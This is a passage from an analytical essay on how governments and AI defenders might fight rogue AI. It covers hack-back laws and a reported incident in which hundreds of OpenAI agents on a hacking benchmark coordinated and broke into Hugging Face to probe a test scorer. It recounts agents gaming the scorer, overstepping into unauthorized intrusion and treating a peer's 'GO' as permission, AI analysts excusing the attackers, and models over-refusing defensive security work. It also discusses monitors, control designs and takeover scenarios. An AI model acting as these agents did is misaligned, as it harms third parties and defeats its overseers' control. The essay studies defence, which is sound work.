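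Participants in every run wanted to shut down infected machines but doubted that the government could. It didn't know which systems were most at risk, and it would need help from the companies, some foreign, that made and ran them. Participants in one run added that the AI would probably have compromised ordinary communications, so officials might not be able to trust a call to those companies. Everyone wanted some way to counterattack, with ideas ranging from isolating a single data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area.

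In two runs, participants argued over what to ask of the public. Some thought civilians might need to destroy dangerous machines themselves. Others objected that this could wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery, an objection much like the one to BrickerBot.

Nobody played the rogue AI, and the exercise had no way to determine whether a response would succeed. It is therefore better evidence of what officials would feel they lacked than of what would work. The scenario is also hard for lawful methods because the AI spreads worldwide before anyone identifies it.

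Many of the missing things, such as contact lists, backup communications and agreed plans, are cheap compared with a war against AI. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found a more basic gap in the lack of clear thresholds for when a loss of control incident should trigger an emergency response. It recommends a shared definition, agreed escalation procedures and regular exercises, and suggests that governments consider mandatory reporting. Without a threshold, officials could spend the first days arguing over whether they had an emergency, and a fast court procedure wouldn't help until they had settled it.

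### Are wider powers a form of imitation?

Governments have started to widen their powers against ordinary hackers. Japan passed an active cyber defense law in May 2025, which comes into force in stages by 2027. It lets the government analyze technical data about some internet traffic that crosses Japan's borders, but not the content of messages. It also lets police, and in the most serious cases the armed forces, enter and disable servers involved in an attack, including those abroad. An independent commission must normally approve this first. In an emergency, officers can act and report to the commission afterwards.

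The United States is considering a larger role for private companies. In July 2026, Senator Mike Lee introduced a bill to revive letters of marque, the licenses that governments once gave private ships to capture enemy vessels. Licensed hackers would split the profits with the government. The bill had not advanced by September, according to Hardy's *Missed the Marque* (2026). A Senate committee also approved a pilot program for private hacking, which drew heavy criticism, according to Waterman's *American Hackers-for-Hire Proposal Sparks Heavy Criticism* (2026).

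President Trump then took a more cautious route, signing a memorandum on August 12 that lets approved companies spy on and disrupt foreign criminal groups on the government's behalf. According to Cooley's *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026), officials from the Justice Department and the Department of Homeland Security must approve each operation, and a company must stop at once if it goes outside the approved scope, for instance by affecting a computer in the United States. Companies could still face prosecution abroad, and no US court has tested the legal exception the program relies on. The memorandum gave officials until October 11 to write the detailed procedures.

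The program might not help much against rogue AI. It targets foreign criminal organizations, and a population of AI copies with no people behind it may not count as one. Approving each operation separately would also be slow.

Powers like these could reasonably be called a form of imitation. The defender enters machines without their owners' consent, as its opponent does, and each new power makes the next one easier to justify. Lee's bill would add a financial motive, because a company that keeps part of what it seizes has a reason to seize as much as it can and overlook the damage. Hiring the most profitable companies would also favor ruthless ones, as in the toy model. Governments could also use powers built for rogue AI against people.

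The counterargument is that defenders can enter other people's machines without becoming like a rogue AI, because entry isn't what makes a rogue AI dangerous. A police officer with a warrant may come through the same door as a burglar, but a judge could have refused the warrant, and the owner can find out what happened and complain. The PlugX warrants had these protections, and each warrant expired after two weeks. Even with a broad power to disable servers, defenders would copy only their opponent's tools and perhaps its speed. They wouldn't need to use software that spreads by itself or disregard the people whose machines they enter.

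This second argument seems stronger for PlugX than for Lee's bill. Its strength for Japan's law depends in large part on how often officers use the emergency exception. If they used it for one operation in 50, the commission would still decide nearly every case in advance. But if they used it for most operations because attackers moved too fast to wait for approval, Japan would have largely given up prior approval without its parliament voting to do so.

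## What has happened when AI defenders faced AI attackers?

Courts, police and cooperative owners can act only after someone notices an attack. In July 2026 the AI platform Hugging Face noticed one that turned out to come from hundreds of OpenAI's agents. This attack is the best-documented case so far of AI defenders facing AI attackers outside a laboratory. More evidence comes from hacking contests between AI agents and from recent efforts to find and fix software flaws with AI.

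### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other people to download. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI's agents first ran commands on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday, July 11. They spread to several internal clusters over the weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains how the company discovered a break-in. Its systems constantly produce security records, nearly all of them harmless, and a language model flags the ones that might matter. Several of the flagged records, taken together, revealed the break-in.

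Hugging Face then used AI agents to work out what the attackers had done. The agents read a log of more than 17,000 of the attackers' actions, reconstructed the timeline, listed the credentials the attackers had touched and separated real damage from decoys. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of days, which let it "match the adversary's speed". The company closed the flaws the attackers had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, revoked the stolen credentials and told the police.

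The defenders resembled the attackers in the tools they used and, to some extent, in their speed. AI sorted the records and read the log, but nothing in Hugging Face's account suggests that it disconnected machines or revoked credentials by itself. The defenders also stayed on their own servers. Because they owned the machines, they could wipe and rebuild them, so they didn't need software that spreads or rewrites itself.

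By the time the defenders removed the agents, though, the agents had run code on 41 production servers, taken full control of at least one and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend had delayed its response.

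It is also unclear how much the defenders contributed to ending the attack. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that many of the agents' runs stopped early on July 12 but couldn't determine why. Hugging Face removed the attackers' remaining access, but the attack may have been much smaller by then.

### Refusals that block defenders

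Hugging Face first tried to analyze the log with leading commercial models that run on their developers' servers. This meant sending them large amounts of real attack code, and the developers' safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. The team switched to GLM-5.2, the Chinese open-weight model, and ran it on the company's own hardware, which also kept the stolen credentials in the log from leaving the company.

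A defender doesn't always need a model as capable as its opponent's. GLM-5.2 was several months behind the best closed models at hacking, but it was apparently good enough for this job, perhaps because explaining a break-in is easier than carrying one out.

Hugging Face's experience was part of a wider pattern. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,390 real examples from a US competition in which college students defend computer networks. Models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a defensive request when it contained words associated with hacking as when it said the same thing in neutral words. They refused 43.8 percent of requests for help making a system harder to attack and 34.3 percent of requests to analyze malware. The models refused more often when users stated that they had permission to do the work.

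The last result is awkward for defenders, but it makes some sense, because a model can't check whether someone has permission and an attacker would make the same claim. A developer can check a customer's identity before an emergency, as the early-access programs do. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that Anthropic merged its programs into three tiers of access in October.

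Some people drew a stronger conclusion from the incident. *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, as saying that attackers "obviously don't respect any guardrails" and that defenders "need the same capabilities". David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI czar, argued that American models shouldn't be limited on tasks that Chinese models perform without difficulty. This illustrates the pessimists' argument about convergence on a small scale, since a rule slowed the defender down and influential people wanted to remove it within days.

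Hugging Face was more careful in its own post, writing, "This is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack. This seems the better conclusion, and Delangue has a commercial interest in the stronger one because his company's business depends on open models. The rule that got in the way limited what a defender could read, so Hugging Face could get around it without giving its AI any new power to act, let alone on other people's computers.

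Removing safeguards for everyone would also help attackers. OpenAI had been testing its models without the safeguards it gives customers. When it later reran the test with the instructions and software that surround its models in ChatGPT, it found that their tendency to break into infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold. These safeguards differ from the filters that blocked Hugging Face, but the result is a reason to be wary of treating safeguards in general as a handicap.

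Running a model privately also takes hardware. One commenter on Hugging Face's post asked whether a small company could do the same without an expensive server, and another replied that four small AI workstations would be enough. Even if that is right, a regional hospital would still need someone who knew how to set them up.

### OpenAI's late discovery

OpenAI learned about the attack from its victim, Hugging Face. According to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, the day after the disclosure, as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later, an alert led OpenAI staff to unusual activity by the company's agents. On July 20, they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in.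 OpenAI announced its involvement the next day.

Delangue had told Forlini on July 20 that Hugging Face believed it caught the attack before the humans behind it became involved. In fact, no humans were behind it, and the company had removed the attackers without knowing who they were.

OpenAI had missed earlier chances to intervene. In late May, one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on duty traced it to a cybersecurity test but decided they didn't need to stop the test. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. OpenAI made repairs and resumed testing on July 7, and four days later its agents were inside Hugging Face.

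The June alert came two weeks before the break-in, which was enough time for almost any approval process, so this incident isn't good evidence that humans are too slow to supervise AI. The staff had the information and the power to stop the test, but they misjudged how serious the problem was. More autonomy for AI defenders would have helped only if the defenders had judged it better than the staff did.

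OpenAI has since changed its rules and now expects responders to pause the activity if they get one of the most severe alerts and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false. They can restart a paused test if the alert turns out to be wrong. OpenAI eventually wants fully automatic shutdowns for severe problems, which would give its defenses some of the attackers' speed, but on machines that OpenAI controls.

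OpenAI also had AI monitors that read its models' written reasoning, but it hadn't run them on these tests. It says its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI had already improved its monitoring methods with hindsight when it made this estimate, so the estimate may overstate how well the monitors would have worked.

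Once OpenAI knew what was happening, it had powers that Hugging Face lacked. It began stopping the tests almost at once, and by July 23 it reported that it had shut down everything running on that family of models and locked away their weights. On July 29, it shut down another version that it had overlooked. OpenAI owned the computers and faced no legal obstacles, yet it took nine days after making the connection to find that version, so a defender searching strangers' machines should expect to miss more.

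### Attackers that wanted a test score

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Some of its tasks are impossible, and agents stuck on them began to exchange messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

They attacked mainly to find out how the test's automatic scorer worked. They had already found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but expected the scorer to check how they got them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check this, so the attack didn't raise their scores.

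This limits what we can learn from the case about a contest with a self-sustaining rogue population. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's later technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved rather cautiously. The agents ran on OpenAI's chips, so OpenAI could end the attack by stopping them. A rogue AI that wanted to survive would have had reason to put copies of itself elsewhere, leave some dormant and return after Hugging Face rebuilt its servers. Nobody knows how well the defenders would have coped.

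The test was also hard because Hugging Face had no warning, the agents found flaws that the company didn't know about, and the agents' developer wasn't yet helping. On balance, the case is discouraging about keeping capable attackers out but mildly encouraging about finding and removing them afterwards.

The agents' influence on one another may matter for defenders too. OpenAI describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some took destructive action to stop the transfer of private data. An agency that ran hundreds of AI defenders could have the same problem if the defenders trusted one another's messages. One might pick up an aim that no person had given it, and the rest might follow within hours, much faster than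 through selection over many months of scoring.

### AI analysts that excused the attackers

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt works at the AI safety organization Redwood Research. The three spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They had about 1,300 extremely long records of individual agents' work, so AI agents did most of the reading. They estimate they used about $400,000 worth of computing.

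The AI analysts were often unreliable. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described the change as innocent. The analyst didn't clearly say that it was malicious. When the investigators asked a second analyst to check, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, partly because the attacker had approval from "the board", which was the message board where the attackers were coordinating.

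Albergotti (2026) sees this as a real-world test of the idea that people will have plenty of AI to use against a rogue AI, and concludes in *Humans can’t fight AI with AI* that the idea "came up short". He compares the second analyst to someone who gives a bank robber the benefit of the doubt because the other robbers approved the job.

The comparison is fair, but his conclusion is too broad. Hugging Face had used AI to detect and reconstruct an attack, and that worked well enough to guide its response. The investigators' analysts failed at a different task, judging motives and deciding what mattered. Wijk and colleagues say a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have done a similar investigation so quickly without AI.

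The choice of analyst probably made things worse. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model that ran about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. They didn't notice any analyst lying, but they aren't confident they would have caught it. They also worried that reading the attackers' messages might make an analyst more inclined to collude. A defender could reduce some of these risks by having a different company's model review the same records and having people read a random sample.

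If the agency that hunts rogue AI lets an AI analyst that excuses attackers decide which incidents its staff see, attackers could benefit even though the analyst hasn't adopted their aims.

### Hacking contests between AI agents

Real attacks are hard to learn from because nobody can rerun them. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, set up 23 matches of 15 minutes each between teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a platform for hacking contests. The two teams received identical computers with security flaws, and each had to protect its own while breaking into the other's. Each team had one agent attacking and one defending. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, so attackers and defenders were roughly evenly matched by design.

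The defending agents had a structural advantage, since they started with full control of the machine they were protecting. An attacking agent received only its target's network address. The results for the 46 teams depend heavily on what counts as a successful defense:

| Result | Teams | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The attacking agent broke into the other computer | 13 | 28.3% |
| The defending agent fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
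| It also kept all services fully available | 11 | 23.9% |
| In addition, nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |

By the loosest standard, defenders succeeded nearly twice as often as attackers, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But 14 of the 25 teams that fixed a flaw failed to keep their services fully available. If those 14 count as failures, the defenders' lead disappears. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points for the disruption.

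The teams did a lot of this damage to themselves. Twelve matches were draws. In eight of the other 11, neither team captured any of the hidden data it was supposed to steal, and the team whose services stayed up better won.

In these figures, a defender that can ignore damage succeeds more than twice as often as one that can't. This gap doesn't quite measure the effect of restraint, because the agents didn't hold back to protect their services. They broke them through clumsiness, and a more skillful agent could have fixed the same flaws without breaking anything. Some of the apparent disadvantage of limiting damage may therefore shrink as models improve, though time spent waiting for a person's approval won't shrink in the same way.

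The study is also too small to show that attack and defense are equally hard. When defenders had to keep services running, attackers' success rate was 4.3 percentage points higher, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 22 points in the attackers' favor to 14 in the defenders'. Fixing one flaw isn't directly comparable to breaking in, because a computer with one flaw fixed may have others. People sometimes had to redirect the agents.

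Two of the researchers, Balassone and Mayoral-Vilches, work for Alias Robotics, the company that develops CAI, the open-source software that ran the agents. The paper ends by urging defenders to adopt it. Their tie to the company doesn't account for the less flattering results, which the researchers report plainly, but it is a reason for someone else to repeat the experiment.

No independent group appears to have done so, and Hack The Box closed that type of contest in June 2025. Later work on CAI addresses different questions. *Cybersecurity AI Benchmark (CAIBench)* (2025) describes 20-minute matches on ten machines that compare one model with another rather than attack with defense. In another paper called *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) argue that AI agents have effectively solved ordinary hacking contests, which have no live opponents, and that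 researchers should switch to contests that do. *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) reports that CAI was 799 times as fast as people on very easy challenges but about as fast as people on the harder ones.

The models have also improved greatly. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) notes that language models found under 20 percent of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 and over 85 percent in 2026. Today's agents would probably do much better than Claude Sonnet 4 at both attack and defense, but we can't tell from the old results which side would gain more.

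### Finding flaws and fixing them

A defender that finds flaws before attackers do can fix them without fighting anyone. In August 2025, the US military research agency DARPA held the final of its AI Cyber Challenge, in which automated systems searched widely used software for flaws that the organizers had planted. The seven finalists' systems together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43 of them. This was strong evidence at the time that AI could both find and patch flaws, and patching 80 percent of the flaws found would be an excellent result in practice.

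The contest left out most of what happens between finding a flaw and fixing it. Someone has to confirm that the flaw is real and report it to the software's maintainers, who have to write or check a patch, make sure it breaks nothing else, and release it. Then every user has to install it.

In Anthropic's Project Glasswing, AI models have found possible software flaws much faster than people have reviewed or fixed them. By early October the models had found more than 29,000 possible flaws in open-source software, but people had been able to review only about 6,000. The security company VulnCheck reported in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) that the total was 37,966 a month later, with nearly 12,000 new findings but only 15 new fixes since September.

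*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Anthropic's public record listed 217 flaws as fixed, while Anthropic had reported another 4,866 to maintainers. By that count, maintainers had fixed about 4 percent of the flaws reported to them.

Defenders have fixed more than the record shows. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *Glasswing* that it covers only open-source software, so it leaves out everything that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. Anthropic reported in May that Palo Alto Networks, another partner, put more than five times as many patches as usual into one release. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* adds that some fixes never get a public notice.

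Some reports may not need a fix. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, decided that 19 of the 34 reports they had published weren't security flaws. They confirmed another six as low-risk, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *Claude狂挖3.8万个漏洞，竟然管挖不管埋？* (2026).

Even so, the gap is real, and it seems widest where maintainers have the least time. Some asked Anthropic to slow down. A serious flaw takes about two weeks to fix on average, so a project that fixes them one at a time can fix about 26 a year, and 100 valid reports would take it nearly four years.

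More computing power for finding flaws won't shorten that queue. AI can also write patches, but in the contests on Hack The Box, most agents that fixed something failed to keep services fully available. Newer models may be more careful, but maintainers would still be right to check their patches before sending them to millions of users. More money and staff for maintainers would help, and so would patches that come with tests showing they work. Copying the attackers wouldn't help, because they don't need to keep the software running.

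### A flaw in PHP

The gap between finding flaws and fixing them matters most in software that many people use. In November 2026, 量子位 reported that AI had recently found a major security flaw deep in PHP, a programming language that many websites use, and 948 flaws in the core of the Linux operating system.

If defenders find such a flaw first, PHP's maintainers have a chance to write a patch before anyone attacks. But each website stays exposed until its owner installs the patch, and AI can turn a published patch into a working attack, as it did with Firefox.

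An owner who can't update a site right away can limit access to it until it is patched. This harms the site's users, but the owner can do it immediately, without anyone else's permission and without touching an attacker's machine. A news site could manage that for a day, but a hospital that relies on its website to book appointments and share test results would find it much harder.

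## Which methods could defenders copy without copying the aims?

A website owner can limit access until a patch is ready without copying any of the attacker's methods. Defenders who have to find and remove copies of a rogue AI will probably need to use some of its methods, but they may be able to choose which. The choice depends on what they would gain and risk by using each method, and whether they could stop using it later.

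Shared tools, such as scanners for leaked passwords, are the easiest case, because an agency can stop using them at any time. The main risk is theft. The WannaCry worm spread using an attack that the US National Security Agency had developed and lost control of. An agency can't get a stolen tool back, which is another reason to prefer purely defensive ones.

### What a task force copied from al-Qaeda in Iraq

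Speed and autonomy help defenders more but are harder to control. US special operations forces copied both from an enemy in Iraq while remaining under state command.

Major General Stanley McChrystal took over Task Force 714 in October 2003. The Wilson Quarterly's *Learning From Al Qaeda* (2011) describes how his staff drew al-Qaeda in Iraq on a whiteboard as if it were an army, with its leader at the top and rows of lieutenants below. The drawing made less sense as they learned more, because the group was a web of small networks. John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt had argued at RAND in the 1990s that it takes a network to defeat a network, according to Defense One's *How JSOC Harnessed Networks To Take on Terrorists* (2015). McChrystal came to agree, but he explains in Big Think's *Taliban Great Networkers* that he also wanted to keep the military's professionalism and technology.

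The task force was already good at raids but slow to learn from them. Captured computers and phones sat unread in storage rooms. Modern War Institute's *Rapid and Radical Adaptation in Counterinsurgency* describes the new cycle, in which teams found a target, fixed its location, captured or killed it, and quickly studied what they had seized. A daily video briefing eventually linked up to 72 locations, and teams could act on what they learned without asking headquarters. Work that had taken days or weeks now took hours or minutes. Shultz (2018) reports in *The Irreducible Minimum* that the force went from 18 raids in August 2004 to 300 in August 2006.

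The task force caught up with al-Qaeda in Iraq without copying its bombings of aid workers and police recruits. It sent more than 2,000 Iraqis to trial between 2005 and 2007. State command didn't prevent every abuse, though. The New York Times reported in 2006 that members of the force had beaten detainees at a site near Baghdad's airport.

Much of the extra speed came from resources that al-Qaeda lacked. The force brought in analysts from several intelligence agencies, and its surveillance fleet grew from one drone and a helicopter with a camera to dozens of aircraft. An AI defender might also gain more from faster analysis than from fewer approvals. If an agency takes four hours to confirm that a hospital's server is infected and forty minutes to get permission to disconnect it, halving the analysis time saves three times as much time as removing the permission step.

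It is hard to tell how much the raids achieved. Violent incidents across Iraq fell from nearly 1,800 a week in the summer of 2007 to under 200 at the end of 2009. But the United States had also sent 30,000 more troops and changed its strategy, and tens of thousands of Sunni tribesmen had turned against al-Qaeda. Shultz quotes research suggesting that without the tribesmen, violence would still have been at its mid-2006 level when the extra troops left. Shultz's evidence on the raids comes largely from the force's own commanders.

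The comparison with AI fails in several ways. McChrystal's commanders tried to remove al-Qaeda's middle managers faster than it could replace them, so that the replacements would be younger and less experienced, but a rogue AI restored from a backup knows nearly everything the deleted copy knew. McChrystal could also trust his teams with more decisions because they were people with years of training and a shared loyalty. An agency has less reason to trust an AI's judgment. Even at 300 raids a month, McChrystal's teams carried out only about ten a night, while an AI could make far more decisions before anyone noticed a mistake.

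### Copying and mutation in the immune system

The immune system goes further than the task force, because its cells copy and modify themselves. Bacteria and viruses evolve much faster than the animals they infect. *Replaying germinal center evolution on a quantified affinity landscape* describes how vertebrates respond through the rapid evolution of their own B cells, which produce antibodies.

Each B cell has a receptor that can recognize certain molecules. The body makes these receptors by shuffling pieces of genes, which could in theory produce more than 10 trillion kinds. During an infection, B cells with a suitable receptor gather in clusters called germinal centers and go through repeated rounds of copying and selection:

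1. In the cluster's dark zone, the cells divide, and an enzyme called AID causes mutations in their receptor genes.
2. In the light zone, they compete to pick up pieces of the invader and present them to helper T cells.
3. The T cells send survival signals to the most successful B cells, which return to the dark zone to divide again.
4. Cells that don't get enough help die.

A B cell dies by default, and its survival depends partly on signals from other cells. An AI defender could work similarly, shutting down unless its operators renewed its permission to run.

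The body also tends to separate copying from mutation. AID normally causes about one mutation per 1,000 letters of DNA in each generation of cells. Most mutations that matter are harmful, so a cell that divided many times without selection would have mostly worse descendants. *Transient silencing of hypermutation preserves B cell affinity during clonal bursting* (Pae, Schwan and colleagues, 2025) describes mice in which the descendants of one B cell had taken over a whole germinal center. At the normal mutation rate, about 18 of 1,024 cells would still have the original sequence in one of the receptor's genes after ten divisions. In 12 of these takeovers, an average of about a third of the sampled cells still had it. When the researchers made B cells divide rapidly, mutation stopped for about two days and then resumed.

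An agency could follow the same rule by letting a defender copy itself but not change its code. The agency would change the code only in a laboratory, where people would test each new version. This would remove much of the danger that Boudry and Friederich see in feral AI, because selection needs variation among the copies. But the defender would adapt more slowly, and the agency would need a way to stop copies in the field from changing their own code.

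Pillay and Mayer (2026) explain in *Distributed apoptotic checkpoints in B cell selection, tolerance, and autoimmunity* that no single check removes all the B cells that attack the body's own tissue. Some of these cells change their receptors while they are still immature, and others later die or become unresponsive. In one set of mouse experiments, researchers blocked a form of cell death in activated B cells. More cells survived, but strongly self-reactive ones built up in the long-lived populations only when the researchers also blocked cell death at the next stage. In other mice, blocking cell death from before activation onward caused severe autoimmune disease.

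AID can also mutate the wrong genes. *The Complex Interplay between DNA Injury and Repair in Enzymatically Induced Mutagenesis* reports that these include genes that can cause cancer, and that mice otherwise prone to one type of lymphoma didn't develop it without AID. Autoimmune disease is also hard to reverse. Most current treatments suppress the immune system broadly or remove whole groups of its cells, which can leave patients open to infection. An agency that lost control of some of its AI defenders might have to shut down all of them during an attack.

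This record probably makes self-modification look safer than it would be for AI. A B cell can't study the checks on it and plan a way around them, as an AI might. The B cell's mutations also fall mainly in a short stretch of DNA, while an AI that rewrites itself might change the part that determines its aims.

B cells also have an evolutionary reason to be loyal. By the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, a gene for self-sacrifice tends to spread if

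r × b > c

where r is how closely related the helper is to whoever it helps, b is the benefit to them and c is the cost to the helper. Cells in the same body share nearly all their genes, so r is close to 1. Hendrycks points out that AIs are far more closely related to one another than to people. If kinship shaped their behavior at all, it would favor loyalty to other AIs, perhaps including the rogue ones.

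### Digital vermin and hunter/killer AI

RAND published Vermeer's assessment of digital vermin and hunter/killer AI in November 2025. Both tools would spread by themselves, and the vermin would also modify themselves. Vermeer compares the vermin to a fork bomb, a program that starts new processes until it uses up a computer's capacity. The vermin would also resemble malware that mines cryptocurrency on other people's machines, except that their calculations would be useless. The idea came from a RAND colleague, Edward Geist, who originally imagined digital organisms escaping from a simulation and going feral.

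Vermeer doubts that the vermin could keep up with a powerful rogue AI, which might learn to delete them. They would also have to get into machines that the rogue AI already controlled, and it might have fixed the flaws they needed. The vermin would also slow everything else on those machines. On the hospital's server, they could do the same kind of damage as the rogue copy, much as Welchia's pings clogged the networks it was meant to clean.

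Vermeer's main doubt about a hunter/killer AI is still whether people could control one strong enough to win. They could pair it with a guardrail AI that blocks dangerous actions, but the restrictions might make it lose unless it had enough extra computing power to compensate.

Vermeer calls both of them "tool AI", meaning narrow systems with little or no agency. That label seems optimistic for a hunter/killer AI, which would have to choose its own route through other people's computers and respond to an opponent nobody had fully studied. If it needs that much freedom, it loses much of the safety that makes narrow tools attractive.

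Vermeer still considers these tools more likely to work than the other two options in the paper, which are terrible. One is to damage electronics with nuclear explosions in space, which might take about 150 detonations to cover a tenth of the world's land. The other is to shut down the global internet. But Vermeer considered only measures that the United States could take alone, quickly and worldwide. This excluded local steps such as cutting the power to a data center, which Vermeer expects to be an important part of any overall strategy. The paper therefore gives little reason to build a hunter/killer AI while cooperation is still possible. It recommends planning with other countries beforehand to have better choices in a crisis.

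### A coalition of AIs

Defenders could also work as a group, so that none has to be as free or as powerful as the rogue AI. Hendrycks proposes an "AI Leviathan", in which many AIs with different goals would band together, with people's help, against any AI that tried to seize power. The name comes from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's term for a state strong enough to keep the peace. Hendrycks takes the idea from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that groups of people prevent domination by uniting against their strongest members.

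This works only if no AI is stronger than all the others combined and the others act together. Suppose the coalition has 100 members of equal strength and a defector is as strong as 30 of them. If all 100 respond, they are more than three times as strong as the defector, but if 75 wait for someone else to act, the 25 that respond are weaker than it. Hendrycks adds that power is often very concentrated, and that AIs may be hard to destroy even when outnumbered.

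The members would be under selection too. One that uses computing power to police others has less left for growth, so members that do less policing might spread. Hendrycks also warns that AIs could do many things more efficiently without people, which would create pressure to weaken any rule that keeps people involved. One possible remedy is to make the AIs' reproduction depend on people, but Hendrycks expects that selection might eventually favor AIs that get around this.

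The most serious objection is that the coalition could turn against people, because members that can cooperate against a rogue AI can also cooperate against their operators. In a small example, one of OpenAI's agents posted "GO" and another took it as permission to attack Hugging Face.

Using different models should make it less likely that all the defending AIs go along with a bad plan. If five independent AIs each have a 10 percent chance of going along with one, the chance that all five do is 1 in 100,000. If all five are copies of one model and respond in the same way, the chance is still 10 percent. Models that learned from similar data would probably fall in between. Hendrycks thinks a group with differing goals could plausibly be less risky than one powerful AI, which seems right as long as people still decide which members get copied.

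### Bengio's defensive AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award, also thinks people may need AI smarter than themselves to stop rogue AI. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), he relies more on human institutions than Hendrycks, who would have AIs keep one another in check. Bengio proposes a network of nonprofit, mostly publicly funded laboratories in several democracies, whose only mission would be to defend humanity against rogue AI. Their rules would forbid using AI for military or economic dominance.

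The laboratories would share their progress with one another. If one of them accidentally created a rogue AI, or its country stopped being a democracy, the others would have AI of similar strength. This protects well against a single bad government or careless laboratory, but it gives thieves more places to steal a model from. If each of ten laboratories has a 2 percent chance of a theft in a given year, the chance of at least one theft is about 18 percent.

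Bengio would keep many of the defensive methods secret, because a rogue AI could read anything published on the internet. Secrecy would make the methods harder to evade but also harder for outsiders to check. One compromise would be to show them to auditors from other member countries.

Bengio admits that nobody knows how to build an AI that is certain to be safe. A defender with slightly wrong aims might start trying to preserve itself, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal. He later proposed reducing this risk with a "Scientist AI" that would try to understand the world without pursuing goals in it (Bengio, 2025, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*). People could use it to monitor AI agents and block dangerous actions.

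Using a monitor to screen a defender's actions, with people reviewing the ones it blocks, wouldn't copy a rogue AI's autonomy, and it could greatly reduce the number of actions people have to review. Suppose a defender proposes 10,000 disconnections, of which 100 would hurt someone. The monitor blocks 95 percent of the harmful ones and mistakenly blocks 2 percent of the others. People then have to review 293 disconnections instead of 10,000, although five harmful ones still go ahead. If one of those five would disconnect a ventilator system, the agency using the defender may want a person to approve every disconnection in a hospital.

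A monitor without goals may have less reason to deceive people, but it would still have to make good judgments. The AI analysts in the Hugging Face investigation only had to read and report, and some of them still excused the attackers.

### Limits on the defenders

An agency can deploy many defenders without letting them copy themselves. It can start 10,000 copies in its own data centers and ask owners of other machines to install more. A ban on self-copying would mainly stop the agency from reaching machines whose owners don't cooperate.

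The ban also makes other failures less serious. Suppose the agency's 10,000 defenders have permission to run for one day at a time, and the shutdown fails in one of every 1,000. When the operation ends, ten defenders keep running. After ten weeks, the agency still has only ten to look for if they can't copy themselves, but more than 10,000 if their number doubles every week.

Because permission expires, a rogue AI could try to disable the defenders by cutting their connection to the agency. The agency can reduce this risk by sending renewals through several channels and making each permission last longer than a typical outage. But a longer permission also lets a defender that has gone wrong run for longer, so the best length depends on which failure would do more harm.

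Giving each defender a narrow task limits the damage it can do. One AI could look for rogue copies and another check its findings, while a simple program disconnected machines on an approved list. None would need to be able to do the whole job. This division would be slower than a single agent and might miss an attack that no part was designed to recognize. But it would be easy to reverse, because the agency could remove one part without losing the rest.

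Outside audits would help prevent selection for ruthless defenders. In the earlier toy model, loose defenders scored 60 and strict ones 50 before the agency subtracted 15 points for damage. The strict ones end up with the higher score only if auditors find more than two thirds of the damage. If auditors can find only half, doubling the penalty lowers the loose defenders' score to 60 − 0.5 × 30 = 45, the same as if all the damage were found. A larger penalty doesn't help if defenders learn to hide the damage completely, so auditors would need records that the defenders can't alter.

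Auditors should also check what the agency is paying for. Hendrycks repeats a story about colonial Delhi, where the government paid a bounty for dead cobras and people began breeding them. A company paid for each rogue copy it removes would have a similar reason to let a few survive and multiply. Paying it for each week that a hospital's computers stay free of rogue copies would be safer.

### Do emergency exceptions become permanent?

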